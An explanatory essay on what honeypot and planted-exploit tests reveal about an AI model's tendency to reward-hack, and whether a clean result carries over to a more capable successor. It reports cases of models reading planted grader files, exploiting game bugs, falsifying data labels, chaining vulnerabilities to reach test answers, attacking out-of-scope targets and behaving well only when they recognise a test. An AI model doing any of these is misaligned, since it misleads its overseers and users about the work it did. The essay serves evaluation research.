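# What a model declining readily available exploits shows about more capable successors

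## What is being inferred when a model leaves an offered exploit alone?

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other tools. Sometimes they reach a good score by a route nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. To learn how prone a model is to this, testers often leave such a route open on purpose and watch whether the model uses it. If it does not, they have learned something about that model, but they usually also want to know about its more capable successor, which nobody can test yet. Whether the current model's behavior is evidence about the successor depends on assumptions that a simple invented case makes clear.

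Suppose a coding agent has to make a slow program run ten times faster. After an hour, it has made the program three times faster. The script that will grade its work is in the same folder, and the agent has permission to read it. The script only checks that the timing the agent reports in a text file is low enough, and never runs the program. The agent reads the script, notes the weakness, and reports the true timing, which does not pass the check.

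If the agent had written a false number, that would have been an exploit, meaning an action that scores well or completes the task by a route the developers or users did not intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses much the same two-part definition. The first part rules out honest mistakes, which score badly, and the second rules out odd solutions that the user would be glad to have. The readable script is an affordance, meaning anything the test environment lets a model do or see, such as a tool, a file, a permission or a hint. In ordinary use the grader would probably be on another machine, so a tester who copies it into the agent's folder has built an amplified test, one with added affordances that make an exploit easier to find or use than it would normally be. A honeypot is an exploit that testers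 plant to see which models take it.

In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at a task if it tried, and its propensities are its behavioural tendencies. The coding agent is capable of typing a low number into a file. The tester wants to infer its propensity, here the likelihood that it takes an exploit it is able to take. A successor is a later and more capable model, usually from the same developer and with changed training, so both its capabilities and its propensities may differ.

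Real tests look much like the invented one. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, took 89 command-line tasks and added to each a folder containing the reference solution, the grading tests and a note explaining what was in it. When the prompt gave no warning, the five models they tested opened the planted files in 22.7 to 47.7 percent of runs. For *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of tasks that agents can cheat on, other researchers explicitly told agents to look for ways past the grader, across 1,860 tasks and more than 40,000 runs. Cheating under that instruction shows that an agent is able to cheat, but gives little evidence of what it would do unprompted.

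### Four ways a run can end

The exploit rate is the share of runs in which the model takes the exploit. The remaining runs are a mixture. The coding agent might notice the weakness in the script and leave it alone. It might never open the script, in which case it had nothing to refuse. Or it might try the exploit but fail because it wrote the false number in the wrong format. A run counts as a decline only if the model had a usable exploit within reach, noticed it and did not take it. A test in which the model never takes an exploit is a negative result, but it may contain no declines.

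Suppose that in 100 runs the agent takes the exploit 10 times, tries and fails 5 times, declines 20 times, and never opens the script in the other 65. Its exploit rate is 10 percent. But it knew of the weakness in only 35 runs, and it tried to exploit it in 15 of those, or 43 percent. A tester who wants to measure the agent's disposition needs the 43 percent figure, which can't be calculated from the exploit rate alone.

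Models fail to notice exploits often enough to worry about. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid the answer to a word-guessing game in a file and let three models play ten games in a row, with memory of the earlier games, twenty times each. The models often needed several games before they first read the file, so a test that stopped after one game would have recorded many of these sequences as clean. The researchers plotted first use, so some of the delay could be restraint that wore off as losses mounted. In the terminal tasks, file watchers log every read or write of the planted files, which shows whether the agent took the exploit. They log nothing when an agent lists the folder, understands what it holds and moves on. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol left the files alone in 57 of 87 runs without a warning, and the published rates do not show how many of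 those 57 were declines. Roth and colleagues also print some of the same model's reasoning from a run in which the prompt had warned of a vulnerability. In it, the model plans to "avoid exploiting environment quirks or leaked labels". The passage does not mention the planted folder, so the model may have been refusing in principle before it had found an exploit.

Researchers classify failed exploit attempts differently. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives no credit to an agent that crashes the grader but still logs an exploit attempt, because the agent was working against the evaluation. The audit in *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an attempt even if the agent later reverts it or the environment blocks it, provided the commands show the purpose. Other coding schemes don't distinguish a failed attempt from no attempt. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026)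 uses three yes-or-no flags: whether the environment gave a reward, whether the reward came from an exploit, and whether the prompt told the agent to exploit. It describes 1,212 runs as cases where the agent was told to cheat, refused, and failed the task. Since the exploit flag requires a reward, an agent that tried to cheat and got no reward would have the same flags, so some of these refusals may be failed exploits.

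We can't tell from final scores why a model left an exploit alone. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent runs and marked when each agent first looked for a weakness, first tried one, first succeeded, and got a result from it. It found exploitation in 314 runs. In almost none of these could the attempt be linked to the reward using the benchmark's own records.

A test can be designed so that the model almost certainly notices the opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model that followed GPT-5.6 Sol, describes a browsing task in which the agent comes across a simulated message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Both models found the board in at least 97.5 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of runs and Astra in none, so nearly all of Astra's runs were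 refusals rather than failures to notice. Few published rates of zero come with such strong evidence that the model noticed the opportunity, although this one is not quite an exploit, since following the instructions gains no score.

### From one decline to a later model

Someone who takes comfort from the coding agent's restraint may be relying on any of four claims, each of which goes further than the one before it:

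1. The agent declined in these runs.
2. It would decline in this setting generally, over many more runs and with small changes to the task.
3. It would decline in other settings and with other exploits.
4. A stronger successor would decline too.

We can observe that the agent declined the exploit in these runs, as long as the record shows that it noticed the weakness. Everything beyond that is inference. A single run in which the agent writes the false number proves that this model can behave that way, however many clean runs follow, whereas a clean run proves only that the model did not do it that time. A model that cheats now and then would often produce a short series of clean runs.

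A positive result also has limits as evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in some simulated cybersecurity challenges. In a comment that OpenAI published, the institute said this result is notably weaker evidence about real settings if Astra attacks such targets only when it correctly judges them to be simulated.

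Developers' public claims tend to extend test results to other settings and other exploits. OpenAI's launch post for Astra cites a zero on a honeypot test as support for telling users they can delegate to the model with greater confidence. OpenAI is more careful in the system card, warning that the same zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary. Results from the planted-exploit games support that caution. Roth and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, never read a hidden solution file but exploited a bug in the game's source code in 28 percent of trials. A tester who checked only whether the model read the hidden file would have concluded that it did not use exploits.

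Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young name two assumptions behind this inference. Situation-generalization is the assumption that behaviour carries over to the relevant real-world situations. Scaffold-generalization is the assumption that it carries over when the model runs inside other software, with different tools, memory and prompts. They criticize tests that ask a model what it would do in a described scenario. A honeypot test avoids the most serious part of this criticism because the agent actually acts, but it does so inside one scaffold, and users will run the model in many.

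Some evidence is more reassuring. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) pushed models from six families towards or away from particular tendencies, estimated the size of the shift on one benchmark, and found that the estimates predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. So a propensity can be stable enough to carry over from one set of tasks to another. But these tendencies were mild, such as risk aversion or a preference for red over blue, and the researchers had induced them deliberately. The GPT-5.4 result suggests that a reluctance to cheat may not carry over as well.

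### The argument that a successor would decline too

With the successor the inference changes its subject, from one model to another that does not exist yet. It would be easy to dismiss, but there is a respectable argument for it:

- When testers hand over the exploit, the model needs no skill to discover it, so a decline reflects its disposition and not a lack of skill.
- A successor would differ from the tested model mainly in finding exploits unaided.
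- Dispositions carry over from one model to the next.
- The exploits on offer represent those that a successor would meet.

If all of this holds, the only thing the successor will have that the present model lacks is a usable exploit, and the tester has supplied one. In that case, the test has already offered a usable exploit to a model with the successor's disposition, and the model declined it.

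Good test design supports the premise about skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues included exploits that take little ability to carry out, so that they could compare weak and strong models. Some of the weaker models, which had not yet gone through reinforcement learning on reasoning, had trouble getting far enough in a data-entry task to be able to cheat, so their failure to cheat was not evidence of restraint. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues reasoned the same way when they wrote questions easy enough that a wrong answer would reflect a model's leanings. Still, lack of skill is only one rival explanation for a decline. The model may have treated the task as a likely test, the prompt may have made it more cautious, or the testers may have stopped too soon. The premise therefore also depends on how much a count of zero establishes and whether the model would have taken the exploit under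 other test conditions.

The claim that a successor differs from the tested model mainly in its ability to find exploits looks like the weakest of the four. Some exploits take skill to carry out as well as to find, and an easy exploit is a poor substitute for those. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say their own suite may miss more complex exploits by frontier models. One way to check this premise is to ask which strategies are beyond the tested model's ability.

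The message-board result weakens forecasts based on Astra's restraint, because it suggests that dispositions don't reliably carry over from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the board's instructions in about half of its runs, while its successor, Astra, followed them in none. That is good news about Astra, but if training can reduce a disposition this much, it can presumably increase it too. Exploit rates across model generations could show whether such shifts follow a pattern that would support a forecast.

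Whether the offered exploits are representative depends on how many of the possible exploits the test covered. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list a similar assumption among those behind forecasts about future models, that evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm. They argue that nobody can currently justify this assumption for systems acting autonomously, because no method predicts when models will become able to use routes that evaluators didn't think of. They are writing about dangerous capabilities, but the same difficulty applies to propensities.

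The argument also assumes that a model treats an exploit it is handed much like one it has to find. OpenAI's account of a 2026 security incident describes models that used substantial computation looking for a way onto the open internet during a cybersecurity test, then chained vulnerabilities until they reached the test's solutions in another company's database. An agent that has worked its way to an exploit over many steps may treat it differently from one that finds the answers in a folder. If so, a model's declining an offered exploit is weak evidence that it would decline one it had worked to find.

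The inference requires all four premises to be true. Someone who gave each an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, should give about a 41 percent chance to all four being true. The remaining 59 percent is the chance that the model's decision to decline doesn't support the conclusion about its successor. This differs from the chance that the successor cheats, since a successor might decline for reasons unrelated to the argument. Drawing that conclusion from Astra's zero on the honeypot test means applying all four premises to a single published result, and a decision to train or release a stronger model depends on how sure of them one needs to be.

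## How much does a count of zero establish?

A decline is evidence of a safe disposition only to the extent that a model with a worse disposition would have been less likely to decline. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the observed result under one hypothesis by its probability under a rival hypothesis. If exploit-prone models decline an offered exploit as often as exploit-averse ones, the ratio is 1 and the tester learns nothing from a decline.

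If seeing a model take an exploit would raise our confidence that it is prone to doing so, then seeing it decline must lower that confidence at least a little. Absence of evidence is therefore evidence of absence, despite the saying often used to dismiss negative results. But taking an exploit and declining one can differ a lot in strength as evidence.

### Weak and strong tests of the same model

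In an example with invented numbers, a tester thinks it equally likely that a model is exploit-prone or exploit-averse, and knows that an averse model declines 98 percent of the time. In a weak test, perhaps one where cheating gains little, a prone model declines 60 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio for a decline is 98/60, or about 1.6 in favour of the model being averse. After one decline, the chance that the model is prone is (0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.98), or about 38 percent. In a strong test, a prone model declines only 5 percent of the time. The ratio is then nearly 20, and the same single decline leaves about a 5 percent chance that the model is prone.

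If the model had taken the exploit in the weak test, the ratio would have been 40/2, or 20 in the other direction. So taking the exploit in the weak test is about as informative as declining it in the strong one.

These figures assume that the model noticed the exploit and declined it. Suppose instead that the tester knows only that the model did not take the exploit. Suppose also that models of either kind overlook it in 65 percent of runs, as the invented coding agent did. A prone model would then leave the exploit alone about 67 percent of the time even in the strong test, and after a clean run the chance that the model is prone would fall only to about 40 percent. Without a record of what the model noticed, the strong test is slightly worse than the weak one.

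More declines add evidence if the runs are independent. Ten in a row in the weak test would then raise the ratio to about 135 and leave less than a 1 percent chance that the model is prone. But if a prone model declined because the first run looked like a test, later runs will probably look like tests too, and the other nine declines will add very little evidence.

It is hard to know how often a model prone to cheating would still decline an exploit. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked whether each piece of evidence was more likely if a claim was true than if it was false, but they gave no numerical ratios because they considered the inputs highly subjective. A tester could get a rough figure by inducing the tendency in a model, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did with milder tendencies, and counting how often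 that model declines. This figure might make the test look more informative than it is, since a model trained to cheat may do so more openly than one that developed the tendency on its own.

### Carrying the result to a successor

To say anything about a successor, the tester also needs to know how dispositions persist through further training. Suppose, again inventing the numbers, that an averse disposition persists with probability 0.8 and a prone one with probability 0.9. With no test at all, the chance that the successor is averse is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45 percent. A single decline changes this as follows:

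| Result | Chance that the tested model is prone | Chance that the successor is averse |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 50% | 45% |
| Decline in the weak test | 38% | 53% |
| Decline in the strong test | 5% | 77% |

An averse model has an averse successor with probability 0.8, and a prone model has one with probability 0.1. Even certainty that the tested model is averse would therefore make its successor only 80 percent likely to be averse. Each percentage point of confidence gained that the tested model is averse adds 0.7 of a point to the probability that its successor is. If the two probabilities were equal, no test of the current model, however strong, would change the estimate for its successor.

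### From zero events to an upper bound

Testers usually report a count, such as no exploits in n runs. If the true exploit rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" for series of more than 30 patients. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom claimed zero deaths or even zero complications from endoscopic operations.

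Zero exploits in 300 runs gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the exploit rate. Zero in 20,000 runs lowers the bound to 0.015 percent, at which 10 million runs could still include about 1,500 exploits.

The figure of 1,500 applies only if every one of the 10 million runs puts a usable exploit within reach, as the test did. If only one ordinary task in a thousand does so, the figure falls to one or two. This rarity favours honeypots, provided that the model treats planted and natural exploits alike, because 300 runs with a planted exploit would contain as many opportunities as 300,000 ordinary tasks.

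An upper bound is the highest rate that plausibly fits the data, not an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing bounds with estimates can produce incoherent comparisons. Suppose an older model took an exploit in 2 of 100 runs and a newer one in none of 100. A tester who compares the older model's observed rate of 2 percent with the newer model's upper bound of 3 percent will conclude that the newer model is riskier.

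The bound also does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent chance of being below it. That claim requires a prior, a statement of how likely the various rates seemed before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for basing the prior on background knowledge, because upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when used in a later decision. Even priors meant to express ignorance give different results. After 0 of 300, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected exploit rate of 0.33 percent, and the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about half that.

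### Many runs of a few scenarios

The rule of three requires independent draws from the population the tester wants to describe. Suppose the 20,000 clean runs consist of 25 scenarios with 800 runs each. All 800 runs of a scenario share a prompt, a folder layout and a planted file, so a single detail that puts the model off cheating could affect every one of them. The tester can bound the exploit rate within each scenario at about 0.4 percent, but for a claim about other scenarios the sample size is 25, not 20,000. With 25 clean scenarios, the tester can only bound the share of scenarios in which the model would cheat at about 11 percent, since 0.89²⁵ is roughly 0.05.

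A model that always takes the exploit in 5 percent of scenarios and never in the rest would have an overall exploit rate more than 300 times the bound of 0.015 percent. Yet 25 scenarios chosen at random would include none of the scenarios where the model exploits 28 percent of the time, and the tester would then see 20,000 clean runs.

Writing more scenarios is usually a better use of the same budget than rerunning existing ones. If a model took no exploit in 300 different scenarios, run once each, the upper bound on its exploit rate across scenarios would be 1 percent, and the test would need only a small fraction of the runs. Repeated runs are still needed to catch a model that cheats rarely within a given scenario. This reasoning also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample, but in practice testers write the ones they happen to think of. Interpreting OpenAI's zero for Astra on its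 honeypot test therefore requires both the number of runs and the number of distinct scenarios.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Testers can learn more from a small test by recording more than whether the behaviour occurred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces an unwanted behaviour. Two queries that did not produce the behaviour in a test might have probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Testers can use the spread of these probabilities to estimate the highest one in a much larger set of queries.

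Small probabilities also accumulate. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will.

The method comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues turned each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly with that score. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to estimate the score that only one query in, say, 90,000 would exceed.

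They first tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly measuring the probability that a Claude model would produce one particular harmful text. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the data. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

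In another experiment, closer to exploits, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and asked the model two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no prompt in the small test had made the misaligned option the more likely answer, the forecast of that option's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. This is a modest gain, and they caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does with an open-ended prompt.

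This method is harder to apply to honeypot tests. Researchers can compute the probability of a fixed text directly from the model, but an agent may take an exploit in many ways over many steps, so they would have to estimate its probability from repeated runs. When Jones and colleagues used repeated sampling, they drew 100 outputs per query, and 500 where fewer than ten queries had produced anything harmful. A tester who saw a handful of exploits could still use the method, but if each of 25 scenarios gives 0 exploits in 800 runs, there are no ten highest scores to fit a line to.

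The forecast covers only heavier use of the same model. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they checked extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude. The fitted line applies only to one model and one source of queries. In one of their examples, the worst-case risk rose faster when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the queries than when the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Further training could change the elicitation probability of every query, and the method cannot predict by how much.

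### What engineers learned from software that never failed in testing

Reliability engineers faced the problem of zero counts decades ago, when regulators wanted critical aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate such a rate. If a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, a tester running one copy should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still about 114 years.

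Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. For an observer who starts out ignorant of the failure rate, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing, and so even odds of lasting another t hours. If we apply the formula to exploits and count runs instead of hours, a model with 20,000 clean runs has even odds of another 20,000 clean runs and about a 0.2 percent chance that the next 10 million will all be clean.

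An observer with a more favourable prior can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system had an even chance of lasting a million more. Under one prior that gave this result, the chance was already 46 percent before the 1,000 hours, which added only four percentage points. Likewise, someone who concludes from a few hundred declines that a model would cheat less than once in a million opportunities must have mostly believed it already.

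A clean test can still support modest claims, because the infeasible durations come from the extreme requirement. A developer who can accept exploits in 1 percent of opportunities can check that with 300 independent runs. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied ever having proposed a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on how much testing one can pay for. The calculations also don't show that a system is unreliable. Some American telephone switches reportedly kept within three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, though no test before deployment could have established that reliability.

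By 2011 cheaper computing had made much larger tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini observed that doubt then shifts to the test equipment, including whatever decides if an output is correct. Exploit tests have the same weakness. If the detector misses one exploit in five at random, the bound after 300 clean runs rises only from 1 percent to 1.25 percent. But if the detector never flags a certain kind of exploit, no number of clean runs can limit how often that kind might occur.

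Engineers can design a structure for more stress than it will meet in use and expect it to withstand normal conditions. Littlewood and Strigini point out in their 1993 paper that this reasoning requires an identifiable stress factor and a system that responds to it continuously, and that neither condition normally holds for software. A tester who plants an easy exploit as an amplified test reasons similarly, expecting a model that declines it to decline harder ones too. But a planted exploit may differ from a natural one in ways besides being easier.

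The closest analysis of successors in this literature is Littlewood and Strigini's treatment of a developer whose previous products all succeeded. If each product is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, an observer who starts with no knowledge of that chance should, after n successes, give the next product a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 67 percent after one well-behaved model and 83 percent after four in a row. Littlewood and Strigini thought these assumptions were probably optimistic, since the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

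The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have with independent faults. Models from one developer have far more in common than those programs did, including data and training methods, so four clean results on the same honeypot may provide little more evidence than one.

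After a developer trains a model against every exploit seen in testing, the count of clean runs should start again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures afterwards seems to restore confidence. Testing also finds the frequent faults first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A retrained model may likewise keep the exploits that were too rare to show up in testing. The predecessor's record then counts only as part of the prior for the new model, with a weight that depends on how well dispositions persist.

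The engineers' calculations assume that, given the same inputs, a fault is as likely to appear in testing as in use. This is reasonable for an ordinary program, which doesn't behave differently because it is being tested. But a model that recognises a honeypot may behave well only there, in which case the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 however many clean runs the tester collects.

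## Would the model have taken the exploit under other test conditions?

Every negative result comes from one particular set-up, and another might have brought out the exploit. Elicitation is the choice of prompts, tools, effort and training by which testers try to bring out behaviour a model is capable of. When it is incomplete, even a model that is prone to exploits can finish a test without taking one. Suppose the invented coding agent, with the weak grading script in its folder, were such a model. It might still leave the script alone for any of these reasons:

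- It never opened the script, so it didn't know about the weakness.
- It had only one attempt, and it looks for shortcuts only after failing a few times.
- It was running at a low effort setting, or without a tool it needed.
- The prompt told it not to cheat.
- It was under little pressure, because the task was easy or failure cost nothing.
- It recognised the test.

Testers can check most of these conditions by changing the set-up and rerunning the test. It is harder to check whether the model declined the exploit because it recognized the test, since a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test may do so in the new set-up too.

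### Exploits that a model finds late

Roth and colleagues' word-guessing games showed that a short test can easily miss an exploit. Once a model had found and read the file with the answer, it almost always read it again in the later games of its ten-game run. Roth and colleagues call this behaviour addictive and see the repetition as a sign that the models cheat deliberately. Memory may explain much of the repetition, since a model that knows where the file is can easily read it again.

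A single-attempt test can miss cheating that becomes common once a model remembers earlier games. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model that has not yet read the file has a 10 percent chance of doing so in each game, and reads it in every game after that. A tester who runs 20 separate games, with no memory between them, has a 12 percent chance of seeing no exploit. If the model instead remembers earlier games, it has a 65 percent chance of reading the file at least once in ten games, and over 100 games it will cheat in about 91 percent of them on average. Repeating the single-attempt test only measures how the model behaves in its first game, but a user who keeps one agent working for weeks will see behavior closer to that of the hundredth game.

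Two more models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never read the file in the ten-game runs. Another experiment suggests that they hadn't found it. Roth and colleagues hid the answer at six levels of difficulty and ran each model 30 times per level. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location, and both models read it every time. At the next level, the file was in the agent's home folder, but the agent had to list the folder's contents to see it. Neither model read it at that level or any harder one. A tester who had skipped the easiest level might have credited both with restraint. The prompt that gave the location may have sounded like permission to open the file, so the 100 percent could overstate how prone these models are to take the exploit, but the zeros are still poor evidence of restraint.

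Even a real refusal may not last until the end of a run. In one published transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro notices a bug that fills in short guesses with letters from the secret word, and decides not to use it because that would break the rules. A tester who stopped reading there would have recorded that the model declined the exploit, but in the same passage it starts investigating where the game stores the word.

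A model's written reasoning doesn't always show what it noticed. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs that two automated judges had both labelled as reward hacking. The agent identified a specific shortcut or questioned the method's validity in writing in only 59 percent of those runs. If agents that take a shortcut often fail to describe it, an agent's silence in a clean run is weak evidence that it missed the shortcut.

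### Effort, tools and wording

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a weak tendency for exploit rates to rise with reasoning effort, perhaps because finding an exploit takes work. Readers therefore need to know the effort setting behind a negative result, but published evaluations often omit it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and found that only 21.2 percent of the full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on.

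The audit also illustrates how small shortfalls can multiply. If nine independent settings each leave a model with 95 percent of its performance, it keeps 63 percent overall, and at 90 percent each it keeps 39 percent. Real settings interact and can partly compensate for one another, so these figures are not estimates for any actual test. The audit was about capabilities, and finding exploits is one of them, so a poorly equipped agent will find fewer.

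Not every setting matters, though. *BAITBENCH* ran the same tasks in each developer's own agent software and in an alternative called OpenCode. GPT-5.4 took the shortcut in 50.9 percent of runs in its own software and 58.0 percent in OpenCode, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 71.1 to 67.0 percent. With the task settings weighted equally, neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. OpenAI similarly checked Astra's honeypot result by giving the model simulated time budgets of 30 minutes, four hours and a year. It found no attempts under any of them, after a manual review dismissed one flag as a false positive. A lack of time therefore seems unlikely to explain why Astra never tried the honeypot.

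The wording of the prompt can greatly affect how often a model takes an exploit. Roth and colleagues compared prompts that only asked the model to win, prompts that told it to follow the rules, and prompts that explicitly forbade hacks. Exploit rates fell at each step in all five models, although some cheating continued even when forbidden. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, a clearer statement of scope reduced Astra's out-of-scope attacks from 12 percent of runs to 0.4 percent. When a prompt forbids cheating, the test largely measures whether the model obeys that instruction, which most users won't think to include.

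### How much pressure is enough?

A model gains little by cheating on a task it can solve honestly. When Roth and colleagues made their puzzles harder, for instance by cutting the number of guesses in the word game from six to two, exploit rates rose in most models and games. A model that declines exploits on easy tasks may therefore still take them on hard ones.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) applied pressure much more systematically. Each of its 979 scenarios gives an agent a safe tool and a harmful tool that would both complete its task, with instructions that explicitly warn against the harmful one. Whenever the agent uses the safe tool correctly, it gets an error message saying that the fault lies in the system, not in the agent's request. If the agent doesn't switch to the harmful tool, it receives up to twelve messages of increasing severity from increasingly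 senior senders, starting with automated notifications and rising to executives and board members. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent itself, offers of power, or hints that nobody is checking.

The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the harmful tool at any point. The table gives results for five of the twelve models, all older than GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The last column averages only over scenarios in which the model used the harmful tool under its original name. Level 0 means before any pressure message.

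| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name | Average level at first harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% | 1.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash used the harmful tool at almost the same low rate without pressure, but under pressure Gemini 2.0 Flash used it more than six times as often as Claude Sonnet 4. A low rate in an ordinary test is evidently a poor predictor of how a model will behave when its task keeps failing.

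Some of the increase may come from extra chances rather than pressure. The agent has up to 12 turns before the first pressure message and up to 156 in a full run. If GPT-4o had an independent 4.7 percent chance of using the harmful tool at each of the 13 levels, it would have done so in about 47 percent of scenarios, almost exactly what the researchers measured. The same calculation gives 39 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, half its actual rate, and 25 percent for o3, more than twice its actual rate. So extra chances alone can't explain Gemini's result, and o3 seems to have been fairly consistent in what it refused. Sending neutral reminders in place of the pressure messages would help separate the two effects.

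The tool's name mattered too. In one scenario, Sehwag and colleagues took a tool for forcing "privilege escalation" and gave it a name that suggested only direct access to logs. Renaming tools this way raised o3's rate of using the harmful tools under pressure from 10.5 to 40.3 percent, even though the tools' functions and the warnings about their consequences stayed the same. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain this, because when models were asked directly whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, they answered "no" over 99 percent of the time on average.

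More pressure does not always make a better test, because a severe test can give strong reassurance when a model passes but tells us much less when it fails. In *PropensityBench* the safe tool never works, and the messages escalate towards near-total losses. Few users will put an agent in that position, and strong enough pressure may create behaviour that ordinary use would never produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exploit-prone model gives in to extreme pressure 95 percent of the time and an exploit-averse one 50 percent of the time. The prone model is then only 1.9 times as likely as the averse one to take the exploit, while the averse model is 10 times as likely as the prone one to decline it.

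Pressure can also reduce cheating. Roth and colleagues told some models that another model would replace them if they lost. This made little difference overall, but the Claude and Gemini models cheated less. The researchers don't explain why, but the threat may have made the situation look like a test.

A tester can avoid some of these problems by reporting the pressure at which a model first gives in. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually gave in before any pressure message or after the mildest ones, so its result is relevant to ordinary use. GPT-4o typically gave in only at about the sixth message, so its result is easier to dismiss as a product of the test. Difficult tasks are also a more realistic source of pressure than threats from a board member. A successor given longer and harder tasks may face more of this pressure than the tested model did.

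### When the model recognises the test

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, spent three days evaluating a near-final version of Astra, and OpenAI summarises the results in the model's system card. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs (0.17 percent), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 control runs, where the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare.

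By the rule of three, the control runs put an upper bound of 0.015 percent on the falsification rate under that prompt. Astra's baseline rate was about eleven times higher. So even a very large sample with no falsifications did not show how often the same model would falsify on the same task without the explanation.

Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment or misalignment, because the testing period was short and Astra's reasoning often mentioned being evaluated. It did so in 41.1 and 50.6 percent of samples at the two highest effort settings. At the lower of those two settings, the figure for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, was 27.7 percent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the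 model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

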